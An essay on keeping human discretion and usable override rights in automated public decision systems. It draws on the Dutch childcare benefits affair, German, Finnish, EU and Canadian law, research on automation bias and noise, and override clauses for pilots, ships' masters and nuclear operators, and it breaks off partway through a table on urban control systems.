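# Keeping Human Discretion in Automated Systems: Protected Override Rights and Audits for Moral Deskilling

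## Discretion, and how automated systems reduce it

Public agencies, hospitals and companies increasingly handle individual cases with automated decision systems, which are software that either makes the decision or gives a score, classification or recommendation. Often a person remains in the process to approve the output, correct it or hear complaints. Legislators and organisations have tried various measures to ensure that this person exercises judgement, and all of them rely on the concept of discretion, an older idea from law and public administration.

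Discretion is the room an official has to choose between several permissible courses in a particular case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials in the Dutch student grants department used it before the first computers arrived there in the mid-1960s. The rules tied a student's grant to the parents' income. When the parents had no proper accounts, as a small shopkeeper might not, officials estimated the income themselves. They knew many of the students, and sometimes telephoned one, or the dean, to ask how things were going.

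Now suppose a computer proposes an amount. If the official departs from the proposal, disregards it or reverses it, that is an override. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence, or to miss what the system missed; an official shows it who accepts a refusal although the letters in the file describe a family with no money. Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a case, weigh it and act on it. Here it would include telling a muddled shopkeeper from a dishonest one. (The worry that people lose this skill once a system takes over the occasions for practising it goes by the name of moral deskilling.)

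Discretion is not good in itself. The same grants officials gave girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Petersen (2021), in *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, points out that a Danish-English dictionary translates the Danish word *vilkårlig* as "arbitrary, random, discretionary". Anyone who wants to protect discretion has to account for its unfair uses as well as its helpful ones.

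### Three stages of bureaucracy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or sanctions. He argued that their routines and shortcuts in effect become public policy. Bovens and Zouridis took over the term and described how computers had changed large street-level agencies in three stages.

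| Stage | Role of the computer | Who decides the single case | Who holds most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores and registers data | A case manager | The case manager, under supervisors and courts |
| Screen-level | Assesses the case and proposes or produces a decision | An official who accepts or rejects it, or only enters the data | Mostly those who set up the program; the official keeps a little |
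| System-level | Carries out the whole process | No person, unless the citizen objects | System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts |

The student grants department went through all of these stages. It first used computers to store data and print letters, but each automated step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a detailed new statute of 1986, form processors replaced these officials, and an application reached a person only if the student lodged an objection. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the form processors began to disappear too.

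Dutch traffic fines were automated more quickly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give just a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Afterwards, cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce the fine if a driver could prove that a road sign was missing, but the new law no longer allowed this.

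*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examines newer cases. In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and settled about 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. Staff handled the rest, which the software had picked out using fraud-risk rules or because the data were incomplete. So even the staff who still make decisions see only cases selected by parameters that someone else set.

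The thesis has limits, most of which its authors state themselves. They based it on agencies that process cases in bulk under detailed law, and made no claim about teachers or nurses. They cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that discretion in such agencies becomes hidden more than it moves, because staff can still shape the data they enter. I don't think this preserves discretion in any useful sense, since nobody can supervise or defend a choice that officials have to disguise as data entry.

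Automation also has benefits. An automated grant system, for example, is not influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car. Busch and Henriksen (2018), in their literature review *Digital Discretion*, suggest that digital discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily, which is automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three types of bureaucracy. This matters because most safeguards prescribe the same arrangement, in which a person works from a system's recommendation.

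### Four ways a system removes discretion

Automated systems reduce discretion most plainly when they provide no field for an exception. Ontario introduced welfare software with pre-set menus and an audit trail, partly to curb what it saw as over-generous caseworkers. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, recounts how caseworkers used complicated workarounds to recover some of their former judgement. In Arkansas, an app for verifying the hours of home carers registered a breach whenever a carer left the property, even on an errand for the disabled client. Systems can also limit how officials correct a decision. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, an official who withdrew a decision stored as a two-digit code could not delete the code, only attach a note that it was wrong.

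A system can also make its recommendation the default, so that an official can agree with little effort but has to act to disagree, as with the button in the grants department. Australia sorts unemployed people into bands using a statistical score of their risk of long-term unemployment, and Carney notes that caseworkers have little scope to override the initial band. A health professional can reassess a jobseeker, but only in special circumstances. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but leave the final decision to the caseworker. That control matters because these scores misclassify people. A study of the Flemish tool found that it wrongly put foreign-born jobseekers in the high-risk group 2.6 times as often as other jobseekers.

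Workloads and targets can also reduce discretion. An official may be entitled to depart from the output but have no time to find out whether she should. According to Carney, busy administrators at Australia's benefits agency had too little time to spot keying errors, partly because the printouts of debt calculations were unintelligible, and internal reviewers fell back on checking very basic matters such as whether the claimant had a partner. External tribunal members had the skill to read the calculations, but they corrected only 0.05% of the errors in robodebt, the country's unlawful scheme of automated debt claims.

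The last way transfers discretion to other people and leaves the total amount roughly the same. Somebody has to turn a vague statutory term into a variable, and that choice then applies to every case. The designers of the Dutch student finance system did this with travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Other mistakes of this kind may be harder to find. In the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues examined, even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules, which had grown over many years inside old programs. Ministers and top managers formally approve every new application, so their official authority is unchanged. But a caseworker who thinks the rule is wrong for a particular family now has to dispute a choice made by someone she will never meet.

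### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands has paid parents an allowance towards childcare since 2005. The amount depends on their income and childcare costs, and parents pay part of the costs themselves as a personal contribution. The tax administration pays the allowance in advance and checks it afterwards. Until 2011 it had a poor computer system, so it sometimes did the check five years later.

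The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes what happened to parents who failed the check. A family could lose the allowance for the whole year over an unpaid part of the contribution or a missing signature, although the money had long since gone to the childcare provider. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports one mother's case. The tax office ruled that she had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her husband fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

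The statute, the office's reading of it, the risk model and the officials each played a different role in this case, though people often tell it as a story about an algorithm, which is partly right.

The statute left no room for leniency at the end of the process. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to run like a machine because it handled so many payments, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Under the resulting act, a parent owed the entire difference between the advance and the allowance finally set.

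But the act did not say that the allowance had to be set at zero. That was an interpretation, which the committee called "all or nothing". Professor Marseille, a witness at the inquiry, gave an example of the alternative. A parent has received €10,000 and cannot account for 10% of her personal contribution; the office cuts the allowance by 10% and reclaims €1,000. Under "all or nothing" it reclaimed the full €10,000. In one real case a parent could prove payment of €11,775.56 out of €11,891, and the office set the year's allowance at zero over the missing €115.44. (The court did strike that one down, in April 2019.)

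The tax office defended its severity by arguing that parents who overstated their costs might gamble on escaping a check if they risked only a correction. This is a reasonable concern about fraud, but it doesn't justify treating a missing signature just as severely.

Risk scoring affected who came under suspicion. After a Bulgarian gang was found in 2013 to have collected Dutch benefits using fake addresses, the government ordered more checks before payment. A self-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to select suspect applications, which officials checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality, which made the processing discriminatory, from March 2016 to October 2018 at least. The score did not determine what anyone owed, and some families came under suspicion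 without being selected by the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, after which the office stopped the allowances of whole groups of their clients without examining each case. Managers spoke of 80% guilty and 20% innocent but had no data for these figures. It is hard to say how much of the total harm to attribute to the model, because the 2020 committee's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality.

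Officials had more discretion than they used. In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero. He advised reducing the allowance instead, with an individual assessment in each case, and called the strict reading merely "arguable". The office chose the strict reading and defended it in court, where the Council of State upheld it. After those rulings officials did have little discretion, though experts disagree about how little. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the case law for the committee, thought there were more or less no legal options left for leniency. Marseille and the former government commissioner Michiel Scheltema held that the administration could still have changed its own interpretation.

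In one area officials had wide discretion throughout and used it harshly. If they thought a debt probably came from malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get a repayment plan suited to her income and had to pay everything in 24 equal instalments. They put this label on some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, often without a second assessor. A later random check found the label unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases. Workload was part of the reason. A 2016 memo proposed automatically labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans, though it is unknown whether anyone carried this out. The office also had a financial target. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The affair is therefore not a simple argument for more discretion, since the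 same officials, with the same target, might not have used a hardship clause.

The first corrections came in late 2019. On 23 October the Council of State abandoned its own case law and ruled that the office could set the allowance according to the costs a parent had actually paid. The office also had to weigh the parent's interests, so that the consequences of a decision were not out of proportion to its purpose. The cabinet introduced proportionate payments by decree on 25 December. The court apologised to the parents in 2021, but Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry renewed criticism of the court for continuing to approve "all or nothing" after the consequences were known. The inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the underlying patterns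 were still in place, and recommended a right to personal contact and an enforcement system that always considers individual circumstances.

The affair also suggests the order in which a legislator or an organisation has to take its practical questions. The first is which decisions a person must make. The cabinet answered that in 2004 when it refused the hardship clause, apparently without seeing how much it was deciding. The second is what kind of override that person can actually use, given the file, time and authority available. The third is what protects a person who uses it. In March 2017 an internal adviser at the tax office recommended compensating a group of wronged parents, and the management team decided not to follow her advice. The fourth is who measures whether people override and whether they are right to do so. Nobody checked the malice label systematically until after the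 scandal broke. The last is how much delay, money and error the exceptions are worth. The cabinet was right that exceptions slow down a mass process, so anyone who wants them has to answer this question.

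## Choosing which decisions keep a human judge

A mass administration cannot put a person in front of every case, so an organisation has to sort its decisions before it buys or builds a system. Five questions do most of the sorting:

1. Does the rule leave a choice?
2. Can someone list the exceptions in advance?
3. Can the organisation undo a wrong decision?
4. Will anyone learn that it was wrong?
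5. How many cases are there?

In one hypothetical case, a city charges a fixed €40 fine for every car parked in a paid zone without a ticket. In another, a benefits agency may waive repayment of an overpaid allowance if recovering it would cause undue hardship.

| Question | Parking fine | Hardship waiver |
|---|---|---|
| A choice? | No | Yes: "may" and "undue" |
| Exceptions known in advance? | Mostly: disabled badge, ambulance, broken ticket machine | No |
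| Can the organisation undo it? | Yes, by refunding €40 | Only partly |
| Will anyone learn of an error? | Often, because drivers object | Rarely |
| Number of cases | Very large | Modest |

A computer can issue the fine, but a person should decide objections, because the list of exceptions will miss some drivers, such as one who stopped to help a man who had collapsed on the pavement. A person should also look at the file before the city enforces an unpaid fine. The city can correct a mistake only while the fine is still €40, and a refund comes too late once a bailiff has sold the car.

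A person should decide whether to grant the waiver, because legislators write hardship clauses for cases they could not foresee. Software can still calculate the debt and fetch the documents. It could even grant some waivers alone, such as by dropping every debt under €50, since a wrong approval costs the agency only a little money, while a family wrongly refused a waiver may lose its home.

The fourth question is easy to overlook. A motorist fined despite having a ticket will usually complain. A family that should have had a waiver may pay, borrow or move out, and the agency's records will show a closed file. Officials and programmers then don't find out that they need to do better, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that the decisions are right.

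The number of cases should not determine whether a human decides them, but it does determine how many staff are needed to judge them properly. Suppose the city issues 200,000 fines a year and an official spends ten minutes on each. That takes about 33,000 hours, or 21 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year, and they would spend nearly all of that time confirming that a car had no ticket. If 2,000 families ask for a waiver and each request needs three hours, the agency needs fewer than four full-time staff. If it hires only one half-time official, that person has 24 minutes for each request, which is too little to really judge it.

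Sometimes the answers conflict. The Dutch childcare allowance involved too many payments for people to assess each one, and wrongly recovering money could do damage that a later refund would not repair. In such a case, it is sensible to split the decision so that the computer pays the standard cases and a person decides whether the agency takes back more than a small sum.

### How the law draws the line

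German law makes the first question a condition for full automation. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over whether and how to act. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin for judging whether a vague statutory term fits the facts, a judgement the courts review only in part.

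A decision fails this test if it involves even a small choice. According to a Bundestag paper on aviation law, the aviation authorities could not automate certain fee notices because the fee schedule gave a range and someone had to pick a figure within it. (German fines follow a separate procedure outside the Act, so a fee is the nearest parallel to the parking fine.) A fixed amount avoids the problem, which is why the television and radio licence is one of the few working examples. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, the regional broadcasters may issue fully automated notices as long as the same two kinds of latitude are absent.

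The test leaves some cases unclear. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, point to terms such as "prevailing public interest". Legally, such a term may allow only one right answer, which a court can check in full, yet an algorithm cannot apply it. Some scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding these decisions too, but its legislative history does not support this reading. Conversely, automation may be lawful where the law grants discretion but the facts leave only one acceptable outcome. Internal guidelines that bind an authority's own discretion are a borderline case. They are a worry for the hardship waiver because an agency could adopt a table of income thresholds, declare that nothing remains to be decided, and then automate.

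German law also tries to account for facts that a form misses. When the federal legislature introduced section 35a, it added a duty to consider what a party reports about the individual case, even if the automated process would not pick it up. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) adopted the same sentence for its own administration. Neither text explains how this information would reach an official. Tax law, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe it, is more practical. A tax return leaves automated processing if the risk management system flags it, if staff select it in a random check, or if the taxpayer uses a special section of the form to ask for a person. A similar section for requesting a person could easily be added to the parking fine process.

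This arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the federal chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder, 2025), which commits them to revising their procedure acts by the end of 2027 to make AI easier to use. It also commits the federal government to an enabling rule that would reverse the current default by making automation lawful unless a statute forbids it. The agenda names section 35a but leaves open whether the condition about discretion will remain. According to a progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government aimed to put a bill developing the Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. Bavaria's 2022 digital law already goes further than the federal Act. It drops both conditions of section 35a and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to keep advice and hearings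 available from a human being.

Finland built its rule around the second question. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if the matter contains nothing that the authority has judged in advance to require case-by-case consideration. If it does contain such a part, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the computer. The authority must write the processing rules in advance, so a model that learned its rules from data cannot make the decision. Companion rules on information management require the authority to document the process and make a formal decision before putting it into use. They respond to an objection from the Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee that automation left it unclear which official was responsible for a decision.

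The Finnish law suits the waiver well because an official can judge the hardship while software calculates the instalments. The law's weak point is the prior assessment. An agency convinced that exceptions would disrupt its work, as the Dutch cabinet was in 2004, could conclude in good faith that its cases need no individual consideration.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November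 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of cases where such decisions are allowed, and to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. If a clerk presses a button to confirm the computer's refusal, the organisation can claim that a human decided. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after consulting SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it, and noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap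 in legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that the Court gave up a clear criterion for a vague one. Anyone can establish whether a human took part, but it is hard to prove how much a score influenced that human. The criticism is fair, though the old criterion's clarity mostly helped those who wanted to evade it. As a useful side effect of the ruling, an organisation that wants to show its staff do more than follow the score now needs figures on how often they depart from it. It is less certain how far the judgment applies within a single agency where one unit scores and another decides.

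Canada avoids the problem because its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns one of four impact levels. The level depends largely on the third question above. Level I covers effects that are reversible and brief, Level III covers effects that are difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV covers irreversible ones. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but the two upper levels require specific points of human intervention during the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human", in the 2021 wording that Green (2022) quotes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A revision in June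 2025 kept the levels and this division between them.

The German and Canadian approaches come apart on two kinds of decision. A rule that leaves no choice but has ruinous consequences can run without a person in Germany, if a statute permits it, while in Canada it needs one. A trivial matter of discretion can run without a person in Canada, and Germany forbids it. An organisation does better to ask both questions. (The EU's AI Act works differently again, by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.)

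### Arguments for a human judge

These laws assume that a human decision is worth something in itself, or at least tends to be better. The Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns defends one version of this view in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), based on his idea of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. An algorithm has to generalise because it treats a person as an instance of the features it records. Suppose a widow owes the benefits agency €3,000 because she reported her husband's death to the registry office and assumed that the registry would tell the agency. If the system only has fields for income, savings and household size, she looks like any other debtor who failed to report a change. An official who reads her letter can see that her mistake was reasonable.

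The programmers might reply that they can add a field for bereavement, but the system would then apply a finer generalisation, and the next case would depend on something else. A better objection is that officials also generalise from the debtors they have met before. They do, but an official can hear a reason that is new to her and decide that it counts.

It is now less clear how much of this argument is specific to humans. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed steps. The point about missing fields fits those algorithms well, but a language model can read the widow's letter. It may still give the letter the wrong weight, and somebody would still have to answer for the result.

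In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that citizens can trust an administration with power over them only if someone answers for how that power is used. In their account, accountability works through reward and penalty, to which people respond because they value their time, rank and families' security and dread losing them, whereas software does not respond. An organisation that lets responsibility pass to a system no one can penalise has created what they call an ethics sink. They insist that ethics sinks result from how people design the institution and the technology, and that better design can avoid them.

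Bureaucracies already spread responsibility thinly. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up some of their freedom to act and in exchange carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Putting an official in front of a screen may just expose her to blame without making her responsible in any satisfying sense. But Schmitz and Bryson's argument requires only a clear line of human accountability leading up to elected representatives, not a person in each case. For the parking fine, the official who approved the tariff and the program can be the accountable person. The argument supports a named human behind every decision, but does not by itself show that the waiver needs an individual judge.

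Their other argument comes closer to showing it. Lawmakers cannot specify every case, so officials have to interpret the law, and they do so with different temperaments and convictions. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that this variety benefits the institution because officials correct and complement one another, and because some of them will question an instruction or blow the whistle. Replacing many officials with one system removes that variety. A government that wanted to treat some group unjustly would then need only to change the program, instead of securing the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom would have stalled.

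An official who can refuse an unjust instruction can also refuse a just one. The same power lets a clerk quietly decline to collect a cruel debt or decline to pay foreigners their benefits, and either refusal goes against what an elected parliament wanted. Max Weber, the classic theorist of bureaucracy, expected the good official to carry out orders as if they agreed with his own convictions. Schmitz and Bryson accept the conflict as a trade-off between carrying out the law faithfully and keeping the state stable over the long term. An organisation can reduce the conflict by making refusals visible. If the official must give her reasons and pass the case upwards, a superior or a court can correct her and can also learn that the instruction was bad. The power to refuse would not have been enough in the Dutch affair, where officials had more discretion than they used, but an administration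 with nobody able to refuse lacks even this safeguard.

### Arguments against

The main objection to keeping human judges is that they are inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence on how much professionals differ when they judge identical cases. Executives at one insurance company expected its underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference between two of them was 55%. Among American asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. People harmed by this variation seldom notice it, because each of them sees only one decision.

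The authors separate two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. If the cost of an error grows with its square, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right waiver for each family in a group is €1,000. Half the officials waive €700 and half waive €1,300. They are right on average, so their bias is zero, but their noise is €300 and their mean squared error is 90,000. A program that waives €800 for every family is biased by €200 but has no noise, so its mean squared error is 40,000. By this measure, the program does less damage than the officials, even though it always waives too little.

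The result depends on the families being alike. Suppose instead that half of them deserve €400 and the other half €1,600, and that the officials again miss the right amount by €300 either way. Their score is still 90,000. The program, which cannot tell the two groups apart, gives one group €400 too much and the other €800 too little, so its score rises to 400,000. The choice therefore depends on whether the right answer varies more between cases than officials' judgements vary on the same case. The right answer hardly varies for the parking fine and probably varies a great deal for hardship, though an agency would have to give several officials the same files to find out. Officials' inconsistency can also be reduced without giving up human judgement. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend, among other things, averaging several people's independent judgements.

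Averaging does not help if the officials share a prejudice, as the Dutch grants officials did when they consistently gave girls less money. Green cites American studies in which judges using risk scores to decide on detention before trial often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities. The discrimination came through the judges' discretion. Automated scores discriminate as well, as the Flemish tool for jobseekers did, so replacing officials with a score can exchange one unfairness for another. However, an auditor can run a program again on the same file with only the sex or nationality changed, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the defendant. This is a reason to keep discretion out of decisions that do not need it, and to look for patterns by group in decisions that do.

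In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds the usual justifications for a legal right to a human decision weak. He argues that human minds are also opaque, that humans also rely on generalisations, and that their decisions may be less accurate. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about one in five people given a 20% risk of default will default.

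This standard is attractive for lending, where a borrower has little reason to prefer a manager's wrong answer to a computer's accurate one. But a score can only be calibrated against an outcome, and no later event shows whether a hardship was "undue". An agency could calibrate a prediction that a family will lose its home if it has to repay, and give that prediction to the official, but whether the loss would be undue is a judgement about what the state may ask of people. Huq's doubts are therefore a strong argument against a general right to a human decision, but a much weaker one against keeping a person for decisions like the waiver.

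### Whether people can do what the policies require

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, criticizes the compromise most governments have chosen, in which the system recommends and a person oversees it. He collected 41 documents, of which 23 were enacted or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasize that a human keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

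Green argues that none of these works. The restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision there, and it gives other organisations a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps the output. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only those who know about it and can wait. He reads the research as showing that people given discretion are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they follow wrong outputs and override right ones. London police officers, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He thinks requiring meaningful oversight also fails, because no document defines the term, and its usual components are either already in place without improving results or very hard to achieve.

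The second part of his argument is political. Requiring people to oversee a faulty system when they cannot do so does active harm, because a vendor or agency can answer every complaint by pointing to the human who has the last word, and that human takes the blame when something goes wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and defended it by saying that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to weigh them. In each case, having a person involved made it easier to adopt the tool without first fixing its defects.

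The evidence is slightly more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He notes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of the research also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence, where software has a natural advantage and researchers can check who was right. There is less evidence on whether an official can recognise an undue hardship. The political argument still holds, because it depends only on agencies relying on oversight without finding out whether it works.

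Green would still allow some algorithms and some human oversight, but he would put the burden of proof on the institution, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify this in writing. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even with human oversight. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must present evidence that they can do so and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it may start using the algorithm only after the proposal has passed public review and won democratic approval.

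The first stage of Green's proposal, which requires evidence, is more convincing than the second, which requires public approval. Public approval offers limited protection to people with few votes and little sympathy, such as suspected benefit fraudsters. The Dutch parliament passed the act that had no hardship clause. A requirement for evidence is harder to treat as a formality. Suppose the benefits agency wants to show its officials a score for each family that asks for a waiver. It would first have to let some officials decide with the score and others without it, on the same files. Experienced colleagues would then assess the results without knowing which officials had seen the score. If the officials with the score did no better, the agency would have to leave it out and let officials decide by reading the families' letters.

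## Designing an override that people can use

An agency that shows a person a system's recommendation but leaves the decision to her also has to give her a way to disagree. For example, a program might compare the income that benefit claimants declare with the wages their employers report, and recommend suspending the benefit when the figures differ. A caseworker then decides. To make the override usable, the agency has to decide who may use it, on what grounds, within what time, how far they may depart from the recommendation, what the system does instead, what reason they record, and who may reverse their decision.

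### The parts of an override

The person who knows the file should hold the override and be able to use it alone. If the form needs a team leader's signature, the override in effect belongs to the team leader, who hasn't read the claimant's letter.

The grounds for an override should cover more than errors in the data. If the menu offers only "wrong person" and "wrong amount", a caseworker has no ground to select for a claimant whose figures are correct but whose extra income was a single payment of holiday pay from a job she has since lost. Very loose grounds, such as "where appropriate", give the caseworker nothing to cite when someone asks why she overrode the system.

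The time limit has to allow for both the days before the suspension takes effect and the minutes the caseworker can spend on the file. Even with ten working days, a caseworker with 400 proposals waiting has only twelve minutes for each if she does nothing else.

A caseworker also needs options between yes and no. She may think the agency should withhold €150 of an €800 benefit. If the program lets her suspend only all of it or none, she has to make a decision she believes is wrong.

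When the caseworker rejects the proposal, the system needs a fallback state, the engineering term for a condition a machine can safely return to. Here the obvious fallback is to keep paying the claimant. A badly designed program might instead hold the payment until someone enters a new decision, so that the claimant misses her rent even though the caseworker sided with her. It might also make the same proposal next month from the same data.

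If a caseworker records her reason for a decision, a colleague can check the decision later. The agency should ask for a reason whether she accepts or rejects the proposal, since otherwise disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. What she has to answer for also matters. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors than people who had to answer only for a separate tracking task, or for nothing. By analogy, a caseworker should answer for the quality of her decisions rather than the number of files she clears.

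Someone must also be able to correct a caseworker who favours her friends. But if a superior can reverse her decision without saying so or reading the file, she can only recommend an outcome.

### Pilots, ships' masters and nuclear operators

Safety law gave some people the authority to depart from rules or orders long before agencies had software to recommend suspensions. Its drafters were thinking of regulations, shipowners and licences, so the clauses do not mention a system's output, but they settle several parts of an override's design.

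| | Pilot in command (14 CFR 91.3) | Ship's master (SOLAS V/34-1) | Nuclear licensee (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May depart from | Any of the general flight rules in the same part | Orders of the owner, charterer, operating company or anyone else | A licence condition or technical specification |
| Threshold | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | The master judges the decision necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment | An emergency in which the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent |
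| Approval | None | None | At least a licensed senior operator |
| Duty to report | In writing, if the regulator asks | None in the clause itself | To the regulator within an hour, under 10 CFR 50.72 |

The American rule for pilots is the simplest. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), makes the pilot the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency she may break the rules, but only as far as the emergency requires.

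The clause in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), as shipinspection.eu quotes it, forbids the owner and everyone else to "prevent or restrict" the master from taking such a decision, and does not require an emergency. An earlier version, in the 2002 text of *SOLAS V on safety of navigation*, protected decisions necessary for "safe navigation". Other regulations in that text did require the ship to record incidents important to safety, and a master who did not go to the aid of people in distress had to enter the reason in the logbook.

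Nuclear plants in the United States operate under licences with detailed technical specifications. Chilk (1982), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded a 5–0 vote of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to publish a proposed rule on how these conditions apply in an emergency. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that, under the resulting approval requirement, the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may authorise a departure. The newer part 53 of the regulations (eCFR) repeats this minimum rank almost word for word, but also allows a "generally licensed reactor operator" to approve.

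In all three fields the person acts first and explains afterwards. Even the nuclear rule, which gives the individual the least discretion, requires only a senior operator's approval, so nobody has to wait for the regulator. A benefits agency can copy this approach, but it should not use the word "emergency". An engine fire is rare and everyone on the flight deck notices it, whereas the file of a family about to miss its rent looks like any other. The master's clause is a better model because it relies on "professional judgement". A reviewer can then assess whether the decision was reasonable given what the caseworker knew, even if it turned out badly.

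A contract can undermine this kind of authority. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, published one about short-sea cargo ships whose charter contracts required berthing on the starboard side whatever the wind, tide or current. Masters who called for extra tugs faced an "inquisition", and the contracts allowed the removal of those who disobeyed the charterer. People who use an override therefore also need protection.

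### An override for city residents

People who live with automated traffic lights or heating usually have no comparable authority. Mushkani (2025) proposes a right to override these systems in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*. The right serves residents rather than staff, and it stops a whole control policy instead of changing one person's case. Any resident may request an override, but only officials or a civic board can order it.

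| Level | Who decides | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2 | Municipal controller | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality crosses its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

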